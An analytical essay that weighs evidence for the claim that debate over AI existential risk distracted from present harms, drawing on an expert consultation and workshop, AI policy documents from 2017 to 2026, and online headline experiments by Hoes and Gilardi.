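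*Shifting AI controversies* (2023), Shaping AI's report on the workshop, also summarises the answers. Respondents most often named facial recognition, especially in schools, streets and public transport. They also complained about corporate research culture and about bias in data and machines. Many named particular systems, including COMPAS and a hiring program that Amazon had built, as well as the language models GPT and BERT, which were already a concern a year before ChatGPT. Some named Timnit Gebru as the subject of a controversy.

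Many respondents objected to how companies build general-purpose AI, not only to how places such as schools and hospitals use it. They criticised opaque models, data taken without consent, exploited workers and corporate control over infrastructure and research. The problems that Shaping AI describes include neither human extinction nor loss of control over AI. AGI comes up in a dispute over whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, can produce it. People can argue about that without taking a view on whether AGI would be dangerous.

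The project's publicity may have influenced some of these answers, if respondents read it before answering. A description from the University of Warwick and its partners gives three examples of heated debate about AI: new language models, technology companies' firing of experts, and face recognition by police and in schools. All three closely match prominent answers, but they were also well-known disputes that respondents could easily have thought of themselves.

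### One dispute from questionnaire to cardboard

Researchers analysing the consultation linked general topics with "friction objects", the particular systems, companies or uses of AI in which trouble had become visible. One friction object was a disputed 2015 deal in which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share the records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, which was developing an app to detect kidney injury. One of the topics linked to this deal was the use of patient data without consent.

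The team then chose five disputes for which respondents had suggested relatively many research publications, counting investigative journalism and think-tank reports as research. The hospital deal qualified, and the team started from a 2017 article on it by Julia Powles and Hal Hodson. None of the five disputes is about cameras in schools or streets, so this criterion left out the respondents' most common concern. The only dispute about faces concerns a study claiming that a neural network could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs.

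Next, the researchers collected English-language Twitter conversations about each dispute, because respondents had identified Twitter as a prominent place for these debates. They recorded what people disagreed about and who took part. They also drew each conversation as a rectangle, with its width showing how many replies branched off from a tweet and its depth showing how long the reply chains ran. Conversations about the hospital deal were wide and deep. The deal was the only one of the five disputes in which policymakers and legal and medical professionals were prominent.

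The researchers put these results into a dossier for each dispute, with a timeline, a list of the people and organisations involved, and key publications. Participants received the dossiers a week before the workshop, which took place in London on 10 March 2023. Groups of five to seven people each took one dispute and judged it on five scales:

- relevance, from a minor issue to a major harm
- participation, from experts to the public
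- situatedness, from local to global
- power, from few responsible actors to many
- solvability, from easy to hard.

Each participant cut a strip of cardboard whose length showed their judgement, wrote the reason on it and stacked it on a nail. The group then discussed the differences and cut a thicker strip for its shared position. The finished stack was the "shape" of the controversy. Finally, the group made a plasticine model of the controversy it would prefer people to have.

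The hospital group could not agree on one length for participation, so it stacked two strips of different lengths. Experts had started the dispute, but press reports and legal proceedings later drew in the public. The group also thought the problem was both easy and hard to solve, because there was an obvious remedy for the parties' failure to follow existing rules on sharing data, but not for companies' growing control over public data. When it discussed power, the group noted that the data protection regulator had found the NHS, not DeepMind, at fault in July 2017.

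### What the five shapes have in common

The table combines the Twitter results with the groups' judgements, as Shaping AI reports them.

| Dispute | Main topics on Twitter | Most prominent on Twitter | Who takes part, according to the group | Solvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Bias, racism, transparency | Media, activists | Experts and policymakers | Easy and hard |
| Hospital data and DeepMind | Data protection, consent, purpose of sharing | Activists, professions | Experts and publics | Easy and hard |
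| Predicting sexual orientation | Harm, validity, pseudo-science | Researchers, activists | Experts and everybody | Hard |
| Deep learning as a route to AGI | AGI, human and machine learning, limits of deep learning | Technology industry, researchers | Experts | Mostly easy |
| Large language models | Corporate research culture, women in technology, environmental impact | Technology industry, researchers | Experts | Hard |

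The last two disputes are the closest to the later argument over existential risk. The technology industry was most prominent on Twitter in these two, and they were the only ones that the groups assigned to experts alone. This fits the editors' idea that AI controversies often restore the ranking of experts over lay people.

One group judged the AGI dispute mostly easy to solve, which is surprising because researchers have argued about it for decades. The group's reasons suggest that it was answering a different question. It discussed companies that take personal data, regulators who always lag behind, and a public that pays too little attention to harm. It concluded that a solution depended on public education and effective monitoring, but neither would settle whether deep learning can produce AGI. The group met twelve days before the pause letter appeared, and it talked mainly about data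 and regulation. This was only one small group, but its discussion shows how much the priorities of AI-and-society experts could differ from those of the people who wrote the letter.

All five groups thought few actors held power, and the workshop as a whole worried about technology companies' control over infrastructure that others depend on. These results are unsurprising, because the researchers had asked every group about power. The consultation is better evidence of concern about corporate control, because respondents raised it without a scale that mentioned it.

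Some participants resisted the exercise. One member of the COMPAS group asked the moderator to cut a participation strip into many small pieces, to comment on how many people the dispute excluded. The group also compared its finished stack to the statues that Black Lives Matter protesters had toppled, and discussed pulling it down. Someone in the deep learning group objected that machine learning had too many dimensions to fit on a few scales.

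Gobbo and colleagues treat these acts as useful data, interpreting them as criticism of AI, of the particular controversy or of the method itself. They compared photographs with recordings and written notes to guard against over-interpreting the cardboard pieces, though another team might still interpret the same gestures differently. They deliberately let participants decide what the scales meant, so strip lengths cannot be compared between tables. The method is much better at drawing out people's reasons than at measuring their opinions.

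### From deep frictions to wide disputes

The full consultation ran from 2021 to 2023 and covered the UK, France, Germany and Canada. Poletti and colleagues based their distinction between deep frictions and wide controversies on how friction objects and topics appeared together in respondents' answers. Particular applications had sustained connections with specific topics, while generative AI had weaker connections with many. For example, respondents might repeatedly link COMPAS with racial bias, but link ChatGPT only once with each of cheating, copyright, jobs and false information. The claim that AI disputes shifted "from deep to wide controversies" is based on this pattern.

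"Deep" and "wide" meant something different in the Twitter study. There, COMPAS produced the widest conversations and language models the deepest, which looks like the reverse of the later finding. But width on Twitter depends on the number of replies, while width in the consultation depends on the number of topics. A dispute can attract many people and still concern a single topic, as COMPAS did, so a shift from deep to wide does not mean that more people joined in.

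The dates also make the shift harder to interpret. Experts in the 2021 British consultation could not have named ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. If most answers about ChatGPT came from the other three countries, some of the apparent change over time could reflect differences between countries, or between the networks through which each team found its experts. To rule this out, the researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release.

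Wide disputes may also become deeper with time. When the consultation ended, ChatGPT was at most about a year old, and few people had used it at work long enough to discover its particular faults. The earlier, much more specific argument over language models centred on one paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and on how Google had treated Gebru. The ChatGPT dispute may therefore have been wide partly because it was new.

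### Asking people who work with AI

In the special issue, Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel describe an inquiry in which 25 French practitioners involved in developing AI drew on their own work to identify 17 AI problems that arose across different kinds of work. In *Accounting for AI problems from practice*, Gourlet and De Mourat (2024) argue that too few people take part in deciding what is wrong with AI, and that this makes people feel powerless over its development.

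The second inquiry was about Foncier Innovant, a project at the French economics ministry to automate work on the land register. Its software searches aerial photographs for buildings and swimming pools that owners have not declared for tax. Practitioners were concerned about how the software would change the work of land registry staff, who would maintain it, and how much the state was outsourcing. They also criticised the administration's lack of transparency and asked how it would evaluate the technology. A national survey would probably not uncover such concerns, because most people have no reason to think about how land registry software is maintained.

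These problems are specific enough for officials to act on. A ministry can publish its contracts or have staff check the software's results, whereas it is hard to know how to respond to a general fear of AI. But practitioners are likely to describe problems they have met at work, so the method is poor at finding dangers that would arise only from more capable systems. Seventeen problems from 25 people show the variety of trouble AI causes, but not how common each kind is.

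The same laboratory has since studied language models in the workplace. In *Artificial Inquiries*, Alcaras, Ricci and colleagues (2025) object to accounts that treat AI as a single disruptive force and ignore how its effects vary between jobs. Their approach suggests that disputes about generative AI need not be broad and vague. If researchers ask a translator and a lawyer who both use ChatGPT about a normal working day, they will probably hear about different problems.

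### Whether existential risk came from outside

The pause letter was already famous when the British team published its report in April 2023. Shaping AI complained that a narrow range of industry voices, such as Musk's, now dominated the debate, although experts had identified many of generative AI's problems in the previous ten years. Readers could take this to mean that outsiders had imposed existential risk on a debate about something else.

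The consultation gives this claim some support. Most answers came before the 2023 letters, so those letters cannot explain what respondents left out. Respondents knew about existential risk, since the period they considered included Bostrom's book and the warnings by Hawking and Musk. They could have named it as an important or overlooked controversy, but it does not appear among their main concerns. British AI-and-society experts were therefore not the reason extinction came to dominate headlines in spring 2023.

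But those experts are only part of the people who study AI. The team recruited people by their interest in AI and society, which describes researchers on discrimination and surveillance better than the safety community. Many contributors to LessWrong would also meet the team's definition of an expert, because they have long experience of their subject and are committed to debating it. If the team had recruited there in 2021, extinction would almost certainly have been near the top of the list, and facial recognition might have been missing. Existential risk came from outside the community the team consulted, but the safety community had already been discussing it for two decades.

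Who answers such invitations also matters. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey write as researchers facing yet another round of consultation, and they reflect on experts' ambivalent role in British and Canadian consultations on AI. People who are tired of being consulted, or who doubt that it changes anything, may not reply, and their views could differ from those of the people who do.

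Question wording also affects how much existential risk appears in the answers. A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and half gave a probability of 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who fear catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* rejects a different criticism, that only a handful of respondents had answered the questions on extinction, by pointing out that at least 95% had answered some version of each type of question. That figure does not address Dietterich's objection, because it excludes people who declined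 the whole survey.

According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London instead used an open question, asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risks. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction but worry more about false information. The British consultation also used an open question, but it asked about controversies rather than dangers. A respondent who privately feared extinction might have left it out because few people in their field were arguing about it.

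A nonprofit organised the pause letter, and academics such as Bengio and Russell signed it, so describing the people behind it as industry voices is also misleading. The description fits the extinction statement better, because company heads signed it, but that statement came after the team's report. Gobbo and colleagues later wrote that hype about AI, including exaggerated claims of existential harm, distracts from less spectacular harms. They cite other people's research for this claim, which the workshop did not test.

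The two communities also agree on more than this argument implies. British respondents blamed the way companies build general-purpose models, and signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to stop training more powerful ones. Both groups traced the problem to the companies' laboratories and wanted more oversight of them, although the respondents feared exploitation and bias while the signatories feared losing control of AI.

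To show that companies or campaigners imposed existential risk on the debate, a researcher would need evidence of how the subject reached people who had not been discussing it. The British team could ask its original respondents the same question again, and also ask when and why they began to consider extinction in their work. The claim would be much stronger if they reported that journalists, funders or officials kept raising a subject they thought unimportant, but "imposed" would be the wrong word if they had changed their minds after reading the arguments or watching AI systems improve.

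## Policy documents: what the debate has done to regulation

Critics of the existential-risk debate make three separate claims about how it has harmed AI regulation. The distraction thesis, applied to law, is that the debate drew officials' attention from present harms to distant ones. The inevitability claim is that the debate made powerful AI seem certain to arrive, so governments stopped asking whether they wanted it. The company-voice claim is that the debate gave AI companies a privileged say in the rules. A single law can support one claim and contradict another. For example, if a parliament neglected discrimination but passed a strict law on catastrophic risk over AI companies' objections, that would be evidence for the distraction thesis and against the company-voice claim.

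Analysts need different documents to test each claim. Drafts, agendas or budgets could support the distraction thesis if they show that officials dropped a protection against a present harm as they added one against catastrophe, but letters or minutes would have to show that the two changes were connected. To test the inevitability claim, analysts have to compare texts from before and after 2023, because officials may have believed AI was inevitable before then. Guest lists can show that companies had access to officials, but to show influence, analysts have to compare what the companies asked for with the final text.

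### National strategies before ChatGPT

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) examined 14 AI strategy documents that governments issued between 2017 and 2021, five from the United States and three each from Germany, France and China. They read the documents closely for how officials argued, and paid less attention to the funding and rules.

The argument was much the same in all four countries. Officials announced that AI was transforming history and warned that rival countries would pull ahead. The German government wrote in 2018 that in this phase "the fast beat the slow". Officials then called for strong leadership because the consequences were hard to foresee. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call is inconsistent with the rest of the argument, since leaders can do little about a force that nobody can stop.

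Officials promised very different futures. The German government linked AI to manufacturing and to constitutional values such as self-determination. President Macron presented it as a humanist project, while Trump's officials promised to empower American workers through the free market. The Chinese government wanted systems that would monitor public safety and detect changes in group psychology. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that states help bring about such futures by funding them, and may later find it too costly or embarrassing to change course.

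Bareis and Katzenbach did not trace the funding, so this "lock-in" remains a prediction. Governments also write strategies to justify action, and Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that strategies for quantum computing or bioengineering may use similar arguments. All 14 documents presented AI as inevitable before ChatGPT and the extinction statement appeared, so the later debate did not create that belief, though it may have strengthened it.

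Some officials did recognise that AI was controversial. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues analysed 49 policy documents and found that the writers presented better governance as a way to resolve public controversies. The writers treated the dominance of a few large companies as part of the problem, and wanted governments and society to play a more active role.

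Liebig, Jobin and colleagues (2024), in *Situating AI policy*, found a less open attitude in Germany. They analysed federal policy documents and interviewed experts. The government concentrated on funding research and supporting industry, and did much less about inequality, discrimination or economic power. They conclude that German policy evades controversies by normalising AI. Officials assume that every sector will use AI, and they deal with any problems through existing institutions and routines. For example, a ministry might assume that schools will use software to mark essays, and leave complaints to the data protection authority, which can protect pupils' data but has no power to decide whether schools should use the software at all.

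Leaving discrimination to routine legal procedures is not always a way of avoiding the issue, since a person who has suffered it may get further in court than in a public debate. But the German findings fit poorly with the distraction thesis, because economic policy, rather than existential risk, crowded out discrimination. *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, a 2024 study, also supports this. It analysed 6,421 statements by German politicians, interest groups, experts and officials, most of whom treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy. *Subnational AI policy*, by Liebig, Güttel and Jobin, examined 34 documents from the German states and found similar priorities, with an emphasis on commercialising AI and moving knowledge from research into industry, alongside some ethical principles.

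### The extinction statement in Strasbourg

On 13 September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues cite this as a sign that fear of catastrophe was already influencing policy. But it is poor evidence that the fear distracted policymakers from present uses of AI, because von der Leyen used the warning to press for the AI Act, which dealt largely with present uses such as hiring, credit and policing. She thanked Parliament for its work on the Act and asked for its adoption "as soon as possible". According to Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, negotiators were due to meet again on 2 October.

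The speech gives more support to the claim about companies' voice in regulation. Von der Leyen proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". She also wanted companies to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily before it came into force, and noted that seven American companies had agreed to voluntary rules.

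Kayser-Bril (2026) emphasises this passage in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. He writes that tobacco companies used to fend off regulation by asking for more research, while AI executives do so by shifting attention to future threats. In his account, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, praised the companies' voluntary rules "a few seconds later", and pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months after that.

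This chronology is misleading. In the speech, about 370 words separate the warning from the voluntary rules, and they include her request to adopt the Act. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the Commission did not propose its main package of changes until November 2025, more than two years after the speech. France, Germany and Italy did try to weaken the rules for general-purpose models in November 2023, but they argued that binding rules would hold back European companies.

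Kayser-Bril also contrasts the new talk of collapse with a 2016 American government document, which he says did not list it as a risk. That year's White House report did discuss superintelligence, though only to set it aside. OpenAI's private lobbying is another problem for his account, because in a 2022 paper for European officials the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. This was the older strategy of playing down the danger, though a company can use different strategies with different audiences.

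### From Bletchley to Paris

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, fits the critics' claims better. The British government limited it mainly to the most capable general-purpose models. Before it opened, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that large companies dominated the event and that the people most affected by AI had little part in it. The letter is evidence of unequal access, and the summit's choice of subject did draw attention away from present harms.

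The summit's declaration was broader. The 28 participating countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction, and they also covered fairness, bias and privacy. During the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked in a speech in London whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an order that required developers of powerful models to report safety tests and told federal agencies to act against discrimination, so the debate about catastrophe did not stop his administration from working on both.

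Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the French government called the event the AI Action Summit. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the change of name to a backlash after no dangerous superintelligence appeared. The foundation, which has ties to Germany's liberal party, also mentions the new American government and the success of China's DeepSeek. But both came in January 2025, too late to explain a name the French government was already using in 2024. Macron's desire for investment may have influenced the choice, and he announced 109 billion euros of it for France. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

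If the distraction thesis is right and talk of catastrophe had been drawing attention away from present harms, those harms should have received more attention once governments lost interest in catastrophe. The Paris statement did cover work, inequality and the environment, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. During the summit, the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law to help people claim compensation for harm from AI. Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The British announcement is one of the clearest documents supporting the distraction thesis, because it named both the risks the institute would study and one it would leave out. However, the government chose crime and national security over bias when ministers also wanted good relations with Trump, so concern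 about extinction may have had little to do with the choice.

### California's SB 1047

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation suggests that California's bill SB 1047 is perhaps the best example of how wealthy donors who worry about existential risk have influenced politics. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft the bill through its political arm. Legislators passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, though Bareis and colleagues date the veto to August.

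Bareis and colleagues quote a description of the bill as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", but its provisions were more concrete than that suggests. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it defined critical harm by events such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would therefore have addressed a future danger by placing immediate duties on companies.

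SB 1047 is strong evidence against the idea that companies talk about catastrophe to get the laws they want. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement. Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The companies had influence over the bill, but most of them used it to oppose a law on catastrophic risk.

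Newsom's veto message also complicates the distraction thesis. He objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them for important decisions or with sensitive data. Critics of the existential-risk debate often make a similar point. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, including measures on deepfakes and training data.

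The failure of AB 2930 in the same session deserves more study. The bill, which targeted discrimination by automated decision systems, died at the end of August without a final vote. Industry groups had opposed it, and amendments had already narrowed it. If legislators' emails showed that they dropped it because SB 1047 was taking up their time, the distraction thesis would have a specific case to support it. The passage of SB 1047 and the failure of AB 2930 are weak evidence by themselves, since hundreds of bills fail in Sacramento every year.

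### Thiel, Andreessen and Washington

Bareis and colleagues write that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Andreessen's public record contradicts this. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone to an apocalyptic cult, and his firm campaigned against SB 1047.

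Thiel's record is less consistent. He was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and so helped pay for the research community behind many of the warnings, but his later views were very different. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, note that Thiel thinks technology is stagnating, wants more freedom for entrepreneurs, and sees an "apocalyptic" threat in world government. The world government he fears is close to the international control that MIRI wants.

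American policy in 2025 also moved away from the existential-risk agenda. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, ending the duty to report safety tests. Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Musk is a better example for Bareis and colleagues, since he had warned of extinction for a decade and worked closely with Trump in early 2025. But his government job was cutting spending and staff, and Trump revoked the order while they were allies.

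The claim is better supported if "existential-risk agenda" is replaced with "investors' agenda". Andreessen's firm wanted fewer rules, and one of its former partners became a White House adviser on AI. This supports the claim that companies have a privileged voice in policy, but the people with that access were arguing that fear of AI was foolish. It would be a mistake to attribute their influence to the debate over extinction unless documents showed that alarm about AI helped them gain it.

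### Objections from AI Now and AlgorithmWatch

In 2025, the AI Now Institute argued that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability", because if one company does not build it, another will. The institute said this gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI people already use. It also argued that existential-risk arguments encouraged an arms race with China, including stricter export controls, and reduced the policy debate to a choice between going faster and slowing down.

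The argument about export controls is only partly convincing. The first chip controls date from October 2022, so the 2023 debate cannot explain them, though it could have helped officials justify stricter ones later. The institute's point about expertise is stronger. People who build AI, or use it fluently, are listened to on medicine or education even if they have worked in neither. Nurses and parents' groups have to demand a say in how hospitals and schools use AI, and often get only a token role. When company heads say AI will transform every job, they tend to treat workers as passive.

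Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists and effective altruists calculate them. If a trillion people could live in the future, and a research grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected gain is a million lives, far more than a new hospital could save. Loi and colleagues argue that the probability is only somebody's judgement, while the enormous number of future people guarantees the result. The calculation also leaves out rights and dignity because they can't be quantified.

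Loi and colleagues also describe a route to catastrophe that longtermist calculations tend to neglect. Human rights violations may weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate against any serious danger, including AI. On this view, protecting people now is part of preventing disaster later. Loi and colleagues admit that more research is needed to show how far longtermists neglect such risks.

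Their philosophical criticism does not show that legislators reason this way. The definitions of catastrophe in California's SB 1047 and its successor refer to deaths, injuries and financial damage, not unborn generations. A legislator could support either bill without caring about the far future.

As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship programme, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the programme had access to a senator's office, but the four senators' agenda does not suggest that the programme's funders controlled it. Only one of the nine closed forums the senators held in late 2023 was about "doomsday scenarios", while others covered work, elections and privacy. The first forum is better evidence for the claim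 about companies' voice in policy, because its guests included Musk, Altman and the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the idea of AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025) he argues that no machine's intelligence can be unlimited, that people wrongly attribute human desires to machines, and that cleverness alone would not give a machine physical power. He wants governments to deal with particular applications and is wary of sweeping AI regulation. Mueller and AI Now both call AGI a distraction, but AI Now wants much tighter control of AI companies.

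### Whether the two kinds of rules advance together

Defenders of the existential-risk case reply that governments have made progress on both catastrophic risk and present harms at the same time. The record up to 2025 gives this considerable support.

| | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2024 | The AI Act set safety duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | The same law banned some uses and set duties for AI in hiring, credit and policing |
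| California, 2024 | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and training data, but AB 2930 on discrimination died |
| Washington, 2025 | Trump ended the duty to report safety tests | Trump revoked the same order's measures on discrimination, but signed a law against non-consensual sexual images |
| California, 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53, on transparency and reporting for the most powerful models | Two weeks later he signed SB 243, on chatbots that act as companions |

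Biden's order covered both safety tests and discrimination, and Trump revoked the whole order. In that case, people divided over whether to regulate AI at all, and how distant the danger was mattered less. But the table cannot show whether the laws on present harms would have been stronger without the debate over extinction.

The drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are better evidence of distraction. Independent experts wrote the code to help companies comply with the AI Act, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to assess, along with loss of control and biological weapons. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. The final code of July 2025 requires companies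 to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Here discrimination, a present harm, did lose its place on the list while catastrophic risks kept theirs. The drafts do not show why. Companies had pressed for a shorter list, and experts may have thought other parts of the Act dealt with discrimination better. Musk's xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, which suggests that some developers prefer rules on catastrophe. Meta refused to sign any of the code, so this preference was not universal.

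### The Omnibus and the White House accord

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that the defence of the shorter list depends on. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that duties for high-risk AI, which covers uses such as hiring and credit, will now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Many of these duties were due in August 2026, so job applicants in Europe have to wait longer for protection from biased hiring programs. The safety duties for the most powerful general-purpose models had already applied for a year, and they require companies to assess whether their models could escape control.

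The distraction thesis predicts this result, but the Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards and businesses' complaints about costs. The same package contains new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which take effect on 2 December 2026. They followed a scandal in which people used Musk's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. European legislators could evidently act on a present harm when the victims were visible and few companies would defend the practice. Discrimination in hiring is harder to see, and many employers would have to change their software to prevent it.

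American states have continued to legislate on both kinds of danger. California's SB 53 and an Illinois law against AI discrimination in employment both took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits from an earlier draft. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most powerful models, takes effect in January 2027 (*NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, WXXI News, October 2026).

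In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which brought back outside audits as a promise. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (NDTV Profit, September 2026).

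The accord is the best recent evidence for the company-voice claim, because the companies bound by its promises also signed it. Its name also supports the inevitability claim, since it presents superintelligence as something for companies to manage rather than something governments might decide against. Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" three days earlier. But the accord followed the attack on Hugging Face and a summer of warnings, so alarm about losing control of AI did lead to promises that the White House had shown little interest in a year earlier.

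Interest in present harms appears to have continued elsewhere despite the accord. In the same month, a committee of the British Parliament called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator to protect human rights (Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*), although the government had no such bill on its list of bills.

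On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, October 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). The accord's effect will depend on who chooses the auditors, whether the auditors publish their findings, and what happens to a company that fails an audit. Earlier drafts of the accord would show whether government officials asked for more than the companies agreed to.

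## Surveys and experiments: what the debate does to public understanding

The distraction thesis is a claim about ordinary readers as well as lawmakers. If talk of extinction draws people's attention away from present harms, those who have just read about extinction should care less about biased software, false information or lost jobs. Researchers can test this by giving people different things to read and comparing how much they say they care about these harms.

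Many experts assume that talk of AI doom distracts the public from AI's present effects. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess extreme risks, replies that one can care about both. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that popular stories about AI distract the public from what the technology can do now. Morris (2026), in *VET*, warns that stories of doom may end up "usurping focus" from AI's effects on people's health, relationships and education. Neither the interviewees nor Morris had measured whether the public is distracted in this way.

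### Three experiments with headlines

The main test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

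In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up likelihood and importance, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

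The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (1 to 5) | Not asked | +0.25* (1 to 5), +0.31 (1 to 10) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18* (1 to 5) | Not asked | +0.12 (1 to 5), +0.14 (1 to 10) |
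| Likelihood of present harms | Not asked | +0.36 (1 to 10) | +0.07 (1 to 10) |
| Impact of present harms | Not asked | −0.42 (1 to 10) | +0.11 (1 to 10) |

The headlines had some effect, since people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. If the distraction thesis were right, the last three rows would have minus signs, but there is only one. The effect went the other way in February, when people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms.

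The one negative estimate comes from the May experiment, in which people who had read about extinction expected present harms to matter less by 0.42 points out of ten. After correction for multiple tests, this result just missed significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The correction was reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would look significant by luck. But a result so close to the threshold should not be dismissed. The June experiment is better evidence against an effect, because the published figures imply that a drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with its results. However, half the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the June experiment could not show whether Britons react differently.

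The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the finding. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence that the headlines systematically distract people. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Defenders of the existential-risk case have used the stronger claim. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". It adds that Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias she had probably ran against the result.

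Participants in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and expected the two to have about the same impact. The question itself partly accounts for the difference in likelihood. Biased software already exists, so anyone who knows this should rate it as more likely within ten years than human extinction, however much they fear extinction.

### What the headlines leave untested

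Five headlines take a minute or two to read, but people have been hearing about AI and extinction for years. A small effect could build up with repetition, or fade once the subject became familiar. The third experiment partly replicated the first two, but the same team ran it with the same kind of headlines. A replication by other researchers would be more informative if participants read longer articles over several weeks.

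People also have limited time to read, so someone who reads an article about extinction may not read one about a biased hiring program, and may never learn about the program. To measure that loss, a researcher would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms instead. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups and have published their data, so anyone can make the comparison.

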